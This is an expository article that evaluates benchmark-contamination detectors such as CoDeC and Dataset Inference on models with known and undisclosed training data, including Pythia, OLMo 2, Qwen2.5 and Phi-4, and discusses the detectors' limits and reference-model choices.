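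Dataset Inference got 28 right. Its four errors were all on the web pages, where it missed the exposure at every model size. CoDeC scored above 80% on every split, seen or unseen, so it was right in exactly half the cases. These are its scores for two of the sources:

| Text | Pythia 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, seen | 88% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Web pages, unseen | 84% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
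| Parliament, seen | 92% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Parliament, unseen | 96% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The average difference between seen and unseen text across these eight comparisons is zero. On the parliamentary proceedings, the unseen text scored higher at every size, so no other threshold would have helped. This control, which CoDeC's original validation lacked, confirms that the high scores on the Pile mostly reflect familiarity with a kind of text.

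Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in only 12 of 32 cases and wrong in all eight on Hacker News. The generator had only about 2,000 snippets to work with, roughly the size of a benchmark, and wrote unconvincing endings. The text-only classifier recognized these endings with AUCs between 79% and 90%, so the detection scores could add little. For example, adding the scores raised the AUC from 88.0% to 89.9% for the web pages and the smallest Pythia model.

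To check whether the method itself was the problem, Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with endings released by the method's developers, whose generator had trained on nearly all the text in each part of the Pile. The text-only AUCs fell to between 51% and 57%, and the number of correct decisions rose to 23. The method recognized 7 of the 16 seen splits, with no false positives. It can work with enough text, but most benchmarks are far too small, and the GSM8K test split was too small to run the method on at all.

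### Benchmark splits in OLMo 2

The audit's second task is closer to a real benchmark audit. Zarzecki and colleagues tested instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the training and test splits of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, a benchmark of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage. They treated only the GSM8K training split as seen. CoDeC was right in 9 of 18 cases:

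| Split | Treated as | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training | seen | 86% | 56% | 17% |
| GSM8K test | unseen | above 80% | above 80% | 60–80% |
| MMLU training | unseen | below 60% | 60–80% | below 60% |
| MMLU test | unseen | below 60% | below 60% | below 60% |
| DROP training | unseen | above 80% | below 60% | below 60% |
| DROP test | unseen | above 80% | 60–80% | below 60% |

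The scores mostly fell as model size increased, although exposure did not fall. According to Walsh and colleagues, the 7B model is an average of three models that each saw the GSM8K training split once, in the training stage after the main pass over web text. The 13B model is an average of four models, three of which saw the split twice and one four times. The same stage also included copies of GSM8K training problems with different numbers, as well as text based on 11 million synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K.

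Under Zawalski and colleagues' broad definition of contamination, this related material could justify the high scores on the GSM8K test split. But it makes the 13B model's 17% on the training split harder to defend, because the model had seen both that split and a great deal of similar text. It is also unclear why the model scored at least 43 points higher on the test split, since the two splits contain very similar problems.

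The 13B model probably did memorize the training problems. Shi and colleagues compared GSM8K problems and Stack Exchange posts seen in the same stage of OLMo 2's training with matched unseen ones. The average AUC of the zlib score rose from 67% for the 1B model to 83% for the 13B model. A better explanation for the falling CoDeC scores is that larger models use context better, which raises their confidence even in text they have seen. The OLMo 2 results are evidence against Zawalski and colleagues' interpretation that very large models score low because they generalize more and memorize less.

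Dataset Inference was correct in 12 of 18 cases. It classified both GSM8K splits correctly at every model size, but wrongly classified the MMLU and DROP training splits as seen in training by all three models. It used each benchmark's test split as its unseen reference, and the test split may differ from the training split in difficulty, style or construction.

Even a slight mismatch can cause such errors. Suppose a model has seen neither split, and its average loss is 2.0 on the training questions and 2.1 on the test questions, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With 1,000 questions in each group, t is about 3.7 and the p-value about 0.0001. MMLU is especially poorly suited to this comparison because it has no training questions of its own, and the file usually distributed as its training split consists of questions from other benchmarks, such as ARC.

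Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 13 of the 15 cases where it could run. It found exposure in only one of them, the GSM8K training split with the 13B model (p = 0.06).

### Medical and Polish models

Zarzecki and colleagues then applied Dataset Inference and CoDeC to seven medical models, using two sets of exam questions, MedQA-USMLE and MedMCQA. Dataset Inference detected the MedMCQA training split in four of the models but the MedQA training split in none. It gave no false positives on the test splits, so 18 of its 28 decisions were correct.

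CoDeC got 11 right. For the Neeto model, it gave 52% and 43% to the two training splits and 51% and 48% to the test splits. It gave both MedGemma models 0% on the MedQA training split. The prompt format may be responsible, since CoDeC gives 0% when the context makes the next item very easy to predict.

The 11 Polish models, from the PLLuM project, are more informative because some are successive versions of the same model. The base models had not yet trained on the project's instruction data. The "instruct" versions had, and the "chat" versions had also trained on a set of alignment data, which adapts a model to human preferences. The same dataset is therefore seen for some models and unseen for close relatives. These are the CoDeC scores on two of the training splits:

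| Model | Trained on the alignment data | Score on alignment data | Score on manual instructions (seen by all six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-12B chat | yes | 80% | 78% |
| PLLuM-12B instruct | no | 39% | 66% |
| PLLuM-12B-nc chat | yes | 85% | 80% |
| PLLuM-12B-nc instruct | no | 42% | 59% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B chat | yes | 83% | 84% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B instruct | no | 49% | 74% |

All three models that had trained on the alignment data scored at least 80%. The eight that had not, including five base models, scored between 25% and 49%. The chat versions also scored higher on the manually written instructions, but only by 10 to 21 points, compared with 34 to 43 points on the alignment data. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from exposure, not from chat training in general.

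This is CoDeC's strongest result in the audit, and it supports Zawalski and colleagues' advice to compare related models on one dataset. Dataset Inference classified all 11 models as trained on the alignment data, but eight of them were not.

But CoDeC again failed to tell the splits apart. The chat versions scored 79%, 84% and 85% on alignment data held out of training. Comparing versions of a model also fails when the base model already scores high. One Llama-PLLuM base model scored 95% on automatically assembled instructions that it had not trained on, while the instruct and chat versions trained on them scored 94% and 93%.

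### How the audit counted correct decisions

The overall figure of 60% depends partly on how many splits were unseen. A rule that always answers "not trained on", without examining the model, would have been right about every unseen split. The following table compares the detectors with this rule:

| Models | Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC | Always "not trained on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
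| Pythia | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Medical | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Polish | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 | 51 of 66 |
| All | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 | 96 of 144 |

Only Dataset Inference did better than the rule overall, and most of its advantage comes from the Pile, where it had a matched reference. The rule is useless to an auditor because it never finds contamination, so the number of correct decisions is a poor summary of a detector's performance. On OLMo 2, Dataset Inference found all three cases of exposure but wrongly flagged 6 of the 15 unseen cases. CoDeC found one of the three and correctly cleared 8 of the 15 unseen cases.

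The scoring was also somewhat hard on CoDeC, because Zarzecki and colleagues used the developers' marks of 80% and 60% as fixed thresholds and never counted a score between them as correct. Three of CoDeC's nine failures on OLMo 2 were of this kind. An auditor who follows the developers' advice would treat such a score as a reason to compare models, not as a verdict. With the alignment data, any single threshold between 50% and 79% would have classified all 11 models correctly on the training split, whereas the audit's two thresholds left one uncertain.

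A more lenient count would not change the results on the Pile, where all the scores were high. Zarzecki and colleagues ran the detectors with default settings and acknowledge that tuning might improve the results. They also tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, but the 335 decisions do not include those tests because the models' exposure is unknown.

### Whether the "unseen" splits were really unseen

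The labels for OLMo 2 are based on the assumption that its training data contained neither MMLU nor DROP. The published list of sources for the training stage after the main pass supports this, since it names neither benchmark. The list includes FLAN, a large collection of instruction data that could have contained benchmark items, but Walsh and colleagues removed every FLAN document that shared at least 10% of its word sequences with any training, validation or test item in their evaluation suite, which includes MMLU and DROP.

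The main pass is a bigger problem because about 95% of its tokens come from DCLM-baseline, the corpus of filtered web pages in which *Infini-gram mini* found many SQuAD passages. The same search flagged 27.7% of 1,000 sampled MMLU test questions. A question is flagged if at least 80% of its 50-character strings occur in the corpus. Most of the items flagged in DCLM-baseline, across all benchmarks, appear there with the correct answer. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public list of such counts, now gives 28.4% for MMLU.

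*DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the corpus, reports that 0.007% of the documents contain an MMLU question together with one of its answer options. This share is small, but the corpus has about 3 billion documents, so it amounts to around 200,000 of them, easily enough to cover a quarter of the benchmark.

The MMLU test split is therefore better described as partly seen. All three detectors classified it as "not trained on" at every model size, and the audit counted these nine decisions as correct. If the split were counted as seen, CoDeC's result on OLMo 2 would fall from 9 to 6 correct decisions out of 18. However, a question that appeared once among trillions of tokens may leave no detectable trace. The overlap may also have contributed to Dataset Inference's false positives on the MMLU training split, where the test split served as the unseen reference.

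DROP is harder to judge because *Infini-gram mini* did not include it. DROP's passages come from Wikipedia, which was also in OLMo 2's training data, so the models had probably read many of the passages without the questions. *GLaM* (2021), a report on an earlier Google model, found that 9,361 of 9,536 DROP items shared at least one word sequence with that model's training text. If the audit scored the passages along with the questions, much of the DROP text it treated as unseen was probably in the training data.

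The label for the GSM8K test split is better supported. Only 0.2% of the sampled questions appeared in DCLM-baseline. Shi and colleagues also searched OLMo 2's full training corpus and found 1,040 held-out GSM8K problems that each shared less than 20% of their 13-token sequences with it. But such a label holds only for a particular corpus. In the public list, GSM8K overlap is 0.7% for one web crawl from 2025 and 74.2% for the next.

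MMLU or DROP items could still be in the post-training data, which for the 7B and 13B models includes 939,104 instruction prompts. Searching the released files could settle the question. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a new procedure for removing evaluation items from the stage after the main pass, which should make the labels more reliable if someone repeats the audit on that model. But Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contains ZebraLogic puzzles, so the audit would still need to check every stage.

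### Which question the auditor needs answered

CoDeC cannot determine whether a model developer trained on the test split, and its creators do not claim that it can. Dataset Inference comes closer, but only if the benchmark's makers have held back a random subset of the items as a reference.

CoDeC is better suited to testing whether a model is familiar with a kind of data. When Zarzecki and colleagues grouped the datasets they scored on OLMo 2 by origin, sources from the main pass had the highest average score, followed by post-training datasets and then benchmarks used only for evaluation. The groups overlapped too much to classify a single benchmark. But CoDeC took only about three and a half minutes on average, compared with 12 for Dataset Inference and 76 for its post-hoc version. That makes it practical for screening many models and picking out those that differ from related models.

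Auditors often mainly want to know whether a benchmark score overstates a model's ability. Zawalski and colleagues expect that, among models with similar accuracy, those with lower CoDeC scores will generalize better. The audit could not test this because it included no new questions.

OLMo 2 shows that even perfect knowledge of exposure would not fully explain a gain in benchmark accuracy. In one experiment, Walsh and colleagues briefly trained a 7B model on web text mixed with math, including the GSM8K training split and synthetic variants of it. The model's accuracy on 200 GSM8K test problems rose from 28.5% to 63.5%, although the math data did not include the test split. The model may have become better at arithmetic word problems in general, or mainly at problems written in the style of GSM8K. Telling these apart would require testing the model on problems written in a different style.

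## Applying CoDeC to models whose training data are undisclosed

CoDeC is meant for models whose developers do not publish their training data. Zawalski and colleagues used it to survey 44 models, most with undisclosed training data, on 19 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. For comparison, they included two Pythia models, whose training corpus is older than nearly all the benchmarks. Almost all the scores were below 80%, their threshold for strong evidence of contamination.

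Without the training data, nobody can calculate how many of these scores lead to the right conclusion. But the survey allows some partial checks, because it includes both splits of some benchmarks, two years of the same competition, and models built from others in the survey.

### Which scores stand out

Only nine of the nearly 800 scores are above 80%, and another 46 are between 60% and 80%. Seven of the nine are for training splits, which developers may use freely. Five of those seven are for Alibaba's Qwen models on GSM8K, and the other two are for Microsoft's Phi-4 models on HellaSwag.

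The other two are Phi-4-reasoning-plus on AIME 2024 (84%) and Mistral's coding model Devstral-Small on AIME 2025 (82%). Each score is based on 30 problems, so the 95% ranges are wide (about 71% to 97% and 68% to 96%), and neither score is reliably above the threshold.

Zawalski and colleagues say the small number of high scores suggests that none of the models trained directly on benchmark data. This inference is too strong, because some of the Qwen2.5 models discussed below score under 80% on a split that they reportedly trained on.

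Comparing models on the same benchmark reveals clearer outliers:

| Benchmark | Models that stand out | Their scores | Highest score of any other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, test split | three Phi-4 models | 64–72% | 13% |
| RewardBench v1 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 76% | 39% |
| IFEval | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 57% | 34% |

The 40 other models with a HellaSwag score are all at 13% or less, so the benchmark's items do not naturally produce high scores. Something in the training of the Phi-4 models must have made them familiar with this kind of text. They score even higher on the training split (73% to 82%), so the simplest explanation is that Microsoft trained them on that split or text derived from it. The test-split scores do not prove that the models saw test items, because training on some of a benchmark's questions can also raise the CoDeC score of the rest, as the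 fine-tuning experiments with MMLU showed.

Nemotron-Nano is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that NVIDIA trained further. The original Llama model has CoDeC scores of only 29% on RewardBench v1 and 15% on IFEval, so Nemotron-Nano's higher scores must come from NVIDIA's training. Data for teaching a model to grade answers or follow instructions could closely resemble these benchmarks without containing them.

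### Qwen2.5 and the two splits of GSM8K

The survey's most useful check uses the Qwen2.5 models, because their developer, Alibaba, has disclosed how it handled GSM8K in training. According to Zawalski and colleagues, who cite *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Alibaba deliberately trained the models on GSM8K's training split and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. This is weaker than known exposure, because outsiders cannot search the corpus, but it gives a definite prediction that the training split should score higher than the test split.

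| Model | GSM8K training split | GSM8K test split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99% | 24% | 75 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 100% | 27% | 73 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 20% | 48 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 54 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45% | 11% | 34 points |

The prediction holds for all five models. With about 1,000 items per split, even the smallest difference is far too large to be chance.

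Other models score nearly the same on the training and test splits. Llama 3.1 70B scores 19% on both, Mistral 7B scores 9% on the training split and 8% on the test split, and Pythia 12B scores 5% and 6%. These models serve as a control, which most tests on published benchmarks lack. A difference in wording or difficulty between the splits would have affected them too, so exposure is by far the most plausible explanation for the gap in Qwen2.5.

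CoDeC can therefore sometimes tell two splits of a benchmark apart. It could not separate seen from held-out text in the Pile, or seen from held-out MMLU questions after fine-tuning. Zawalski and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to Alibaba's removal of overlapping questions, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the held-out MMLU questions were not copies of the training questions either. The difference may lie in how the models were trained. Sixty steps of fine-tuning on little except MMLU may teach a small model mainly the general form of the questions. A model trained on a vast amount of other math gains less from the form of GSM8K questions, but it could still memorize particular problems if its developer repeated the training split often enough. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how many times Qwen2.5 was trained on those problems.

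The audit by Zarzecki and colleagues found the opposite pattern in OLMo 2, whose 13B version scored much lower on the training split it had seen than on the test split. A large gap in the expected direction is good evidence of exposure if other models show no gap, but the lack of one is not good evidence against exposure.

Zawalski and colleagues say on their project page that CoDeC confirms both that the training split was included and that the test questions were successfully removed. The evidence for inclusion is much better. Suppose that an unexposed version of the 1.5B model would score 15% on the test split, and that confidence drops on 99% of exposed items. The observed score of 24% would then fit about 11% of the test items having been exposed. If the unexposed model would score 24%, the same result would fit no exposure. The test-split score rules out exposure on the scale of the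 training split, but not a leak of some of the questions.

They also conclude that any other developers who used GSM8K's training split made little effort to remove overlaps with the test split, because most other models score about the same on both. But most of these models score below 30% on both splits, so the more natural reading is that CoDeC found no sign of exposure to either. Outside the Qwen family, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models are an exception, scoring 75%, 38% and 50% on the training split but 12% to 15% on the test split.

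### Model size

Of the five Qwen2.5 models, only the two smallest score above 80% on the split they reportedly trained on. The 7B and 14B models fall in the ambiguous range, and the 72B model, at 45%, falls in the range that the CoDeC paper describes as no evidence of contamination. An auditor who applied only the published thresholds to the 72B model would have missed the exposure. Comparison with the test split reveals it, because 45% is four times the model's score on those comparable questions from the same source.

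Zawalski and colleagues observed that the largest models tend to score lowest. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters and scores between 0% and 22%. The researchers suggest that large models generalize more and memorize less.

The experiments with known exposure do not support the second half of this explanation. The OLMo 2 results suggested that larger models score lower because they use context better, and the larger Hubble models memorized text after fewer repetitions. A large model's CoDeC score may therefore be low even if it remembers the benchmark well.

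Some larger models score higher than smaller ones in the same family, however. On the problem texts of MATH-500, Qwen2.5 scores 57% at 1.5B, 70% at 7B, 71% at 14B and 68% at 72B. Llama 3.1 scores 39% on HumanEval at 8B and 63% at 70B. In the Qwen3 family, the 8B model scores 21% on GSM8K's training split, the 14B model 54%, and a later 30B version 96%. Differences in training can evidently outweigh size, so an auditor cannot correct for size by adding a fixed number of points to a large model's score.

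This limits what researchers can claim when they use CoDeC to vet benchmarks for a new study, as *Structural Chain-of-Thought* does. A low score is evidence that the tested model still gains from seeing examples of the benchmark, but not that the benchmark was absent from its training data, least of all for a large model. Readers could judge such a result better if the study also reported the scores of an older model of similar size and the number of items tested.

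### Chat and reasoning training

Post-training can make CoDeC fail altogether. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset that Zawalski and colleagues tried. They traced this to heavy training for chat and reasoning, which left the model poor at predicting ordinary continuous text. After the context example, it keeps assigning probability to ending the text or switching to a dialogue or a chain of reasoning, so the tokens of the next item become less probable, whatever they are.

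The model's confidence fell even when the context was an exact copy of the text to be predicted. Other models gain so much confidence from a copy that a dataset made of one repeated text scores 0%. A tester can quickly check for this problem before an audit by placing each item before itself as context. If the model's confidence often falls, its CoDeC scores don't measure exposure.

GPT-OSS is an extreme case, and Zawalski and colleagues say that variants of a model usually score much alike. Their example is Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version. The survey supports this for some benchmarks but not for others. Each cell below gives the score of the original model, then that of the further-trained one:

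| Models compared | GSM8K test | MMLU-Pro | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | 19%, 24% | 43%, 47% | 39%, 17% | 18%, 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B and its instruction-tuned version | 11%, 11% | 40%, 19% | 11%, 3% | 33%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and its Instruct version | 24%, 27% | 49%, 60% | 60%, 54% | 23%, 43% |

Instruction tuning hardly changes the CoDeC scores on GSM8K, but on LiveCodeBench it raises the scores of two models by 20 points or more and lowers the third model's score to zero. Because the direction of the change differs between models, no simple correction would work. Some of the increases could be due to programming problems in the tuning data. The decreases cannot mean that a model became less exposed to the benchmark, because further training does not undo earlier exposure.

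Further training can also hide exposure that CoDeC had detected. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B both descend from Qwen2.5 14B, so they inherited whatever it had trained on:

| Model | GSM8K training split | GSM8K test split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 54 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60% | 26% | 34 points |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 30% | 29% | 1 point |

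Both developers trained the model further on worked-out reasoning. In NVIDIA's version the gap is gone, although the model it derives from was reportedly trained on one of the splits. Similarly, the AIME 2024 score drops from 64% for Qwen2.5 14B to 11% for DeepSeek's version and 17% for NVIDIA's. Later training can weaken the traces of earlier exposure because the model forgets the text or responds differently to plain text. The scores do not show which happened here, or whether the exposure still affects the models' accuracy.

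An auditor should test both the chat version that people use and, if the developer has released it, the base model. The base model is more likely to retain traces of the main training run, but only the chat version can reveal exposure to the benchmark during post-training.

### Older and newer competition problems

Publication dates offer another way to check CoDeC without a public corpus, because a model cannot have trained on problems from a competition held after its training ended. Zawalski and colleagues scored six instruction-tuned models on many years of an annual mathematics competition. They describe the problems as coming from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the datasets they cite are from AIME. They compared the years up to 2022 with 2023 to 2025 for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and the years up to 2023 with 2024 and 2025 for three Gemma 3 models and Qwen3 8B. In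 every model, the median score was 5 to 15 points higher for the older years, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

This result is consistent with exposure, but problems from different years also differ in other ways. Older problems have been on the web longer, so a model's training data may include more discussions, solutions and imitations of them. The style of the problems may also have changed. The files differ too, since different groups prepared the 2024 and 2025 datasets, and small differences in formatting can change a CoDeC score. The results for the six models are also not all independent, because the newer group consists of the same two years for four of them, and anything unusual about those years would affect all four.

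The boundary between the groups is also imprecise. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, so both models could have trained on some of the competitions in the newer group. If exposure raises the score, including those competitions in the newer group would make the measured difference too small, so the imprecision is not evidence against the method.

The low scores are a bigger problem for an auditor. In the main survey, Qwen3 8B scores 2% on AIME 2024 and 6% on AIME 2025, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B scores 3% and 0%. If the date check used the same procedure, medians 5 to 15 points higher would still be below 20% for both models. CoDeC may have detected a real average difference between groups of years, but no threshold in use would have flagged the older years.

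Qwen2.5 allows a sharper comparison because Alibaba released it in September 2024, after AIME 2024 and before AIME 2025. Its five versions score 57% to 64% on AIME 2024 and 6% to 27% on AIME 2025. Pythia, which was trained on neither, scores 0% to 3% on both, so the 2024 problems do not inherently produce high scores. The average gap for Qwen2.5 is about 49 points, much more than chance would explain even with only 30 problems a year. Qwen2.5 was probably trained on the 2024 problems or close variants of them.

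Llama 3.1 8B also came out between the two competitions, but its base version scores 41% on AIME 2024 and 62% on AIME 2025. The 21-point difference could be chance. The 62% matters more, because it falls in the ambiguous range even though the problems did not exist when Meta released the model. Mistral Large, from November 2024, scores 58% on the same problems, and Phi-4, from December 2024, scores 51%. Scores on these unseen problems range from 3% or less for Pythia to about 60% for newer models, perhaps because the newer models were trained on so many earlier competition problems. Devstral's 82% on AIME 2025 looks less remarkable when compared with these newer models than with Pythia.

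### Choosing reference models

Scores like these show why an auditor needs reference models, but it is hard to find one that is both clean and similar to the suspect model. Zawalski and colleagues suggest Pythia as a clean reference, but its largest version has only 12 billion parameters, and it was trained on far less math, code and instruction data than recent models.

The choice of reference model matters even within the Pythia family. On LiveCodeBench v1, the CoDeC score is 7% for Pythia 1.4B and 31% for Pythia 12B, though neither model can have seen the benchmark. A suspect model scoring 35% would stand out against the 1.4B model but not against the 12B model.

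Recent reference models are closer to the suspect model in ability and training, but they are also more likely to share its exposure to the benchmark. The three Phi-4 models would look normal on HellaSwag if an auditor compared them only with each other. Models built from Qwen2.5 are also poor references for Qwen2.5.

The project page, which now covers more than 60 models, shows why a reference is necessary all the same. One of its benchmarks is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields, which came out in January 2025. These are the scores that Zawalski and colleagues give for some of the models there:

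| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 88% | 87% | 76% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51% | 36% | 55% | 22% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 87% | 81% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-4.6 | 84% | 71% | 45% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 68% | 25% | 59% | 60% |

Qwen2.5 has a CoDeC score of 68% on Humanity's Last Exam, even though Alibaba released the model before the exam was published. The exam's wide range of subjects probably explains the high score. A score of 84% on the exam is only 16 points above Qwen2.5's, whereas 84% on HellaSwag would be over 70 points above most models' scores.

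Llama 4 Scout is a clearer outlier on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the two Pythia models score 25% and 28%. Scout scores only 21% on AIME 2024, so a general failure like that of GPT-OSS does not explain its high scores. Maverick, which Meta released alongside Scout, scores much lower on three of the four benchmarks. Differences in exposure, size or post-training could explain this gap, and a tester cannot separate them without base-model scores.

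Zarzecki and colleagues made a similar comparison using both CoDeC and Dataset Inference. They tested Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B and 12B, Qwen 3 at 1.7B, 4B and 14B, and Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B, on GSM8K, MMLU and DROP. CoDeC scores were elevated for most of the families, and Dataset Inference often indicated training on the benchmarks. Gemma 3's CoDeC scores were consistently lower, and it was the only family that Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K's training split. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that split.

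The GSM8K result deserves more weight than the others because, on OLMo 2, Dataset Inference was right about GSM8K but wrong about the training splits of MMLU and DROP. Its flags for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 on those two benchmarks may therefore also be errors. The larger survey is also consistent with the GSM8K result for Gemma 3, whose versions score between 8% and 15% on both GSM8K splits.

A model may still be contaminated even if two detectors find nothing. CoDeC missed exposure to this same split in the 13B OLMo 2 model, and across the audit the detectors were right in only 60% of cases. The detectors' agreement makes heavy exposure of Gemma 3 less likely, but it does not rule out that the model saw a few copies of the split early in training, or that later training masked the exposure.

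### Reproducing the text of a benchmark

Confidence shifts do not distinguish training on a benchmark's own items from training on similar text. For example, MATH-500 takes its problems from the test split of the MATH dataset. On the problem texts, Qwen2.5 has CoDeC scores of 57% to 71%, compared with 4% and 5% for Pythia and 13% to 17% for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. Qwen2.5's high scores could come from training on the test problems or on MATH's training split, which contains thousands of similar problems.

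On the reference solutions, Qwen2.5 scores only 8% to 20%, much like Pythia's 12% and 14%. Qwen2.5 may have been trained on the problems without their solutions. Alternatively, because solutions share patterns of argument and notation, an in-context example may raise the model's confidence enough to hide any memorization.

Prefix completion is a more direct test of whether a model remembers particular problems. The tester gives the model the first part of a problem and checks whether it writes the original ending word for word. A model that has only learned what competition problems are like should rarely reproduce the exact numbers and conditions in a long ending.

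Short endings can cause false positives. If the missing part is "find the value of x", a competent model may supply it without having seen the problem. The tester can require a minimum length and estimate the false-positive rate with newly written problems cut in the same way. The tester can also remove endings that unrelated models complete. Suppose a suspect model completes 200 of 500 problems, and an older model completes 60, including 50 of those 200. The remaining 150 are better evidence than the full 200. If the suspect also completes 2% of new problems of the same kind, chance would account for only about ten of its 200 completions.

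Such a result would be stronger evidence of exposure than a CoDeC score of 70%, because it identifies the items involved. Testing for recitation would also miss more cases, since a model can be familiar with a problem without being able to recite it. The two measurements are most informative when made on the same base model, before chat training changes how it continues plain text.

Reproduced text can reveal exposure even in models that do not give outsiders the token probabilities CoDeC requires. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* uses such text as part of its evidence that models had seen SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Models reproduced reference fixes or specific details from the problem descriptions word for word, and OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

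OpenAI also found that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. Some of the benchmark's tests check for details that the problem description omits, and a model can learn those details from earlier exposure. A confidence shift cannot reveal this advantage because it measures how well a model predicts a problem's text, not whether the model passes the tests.
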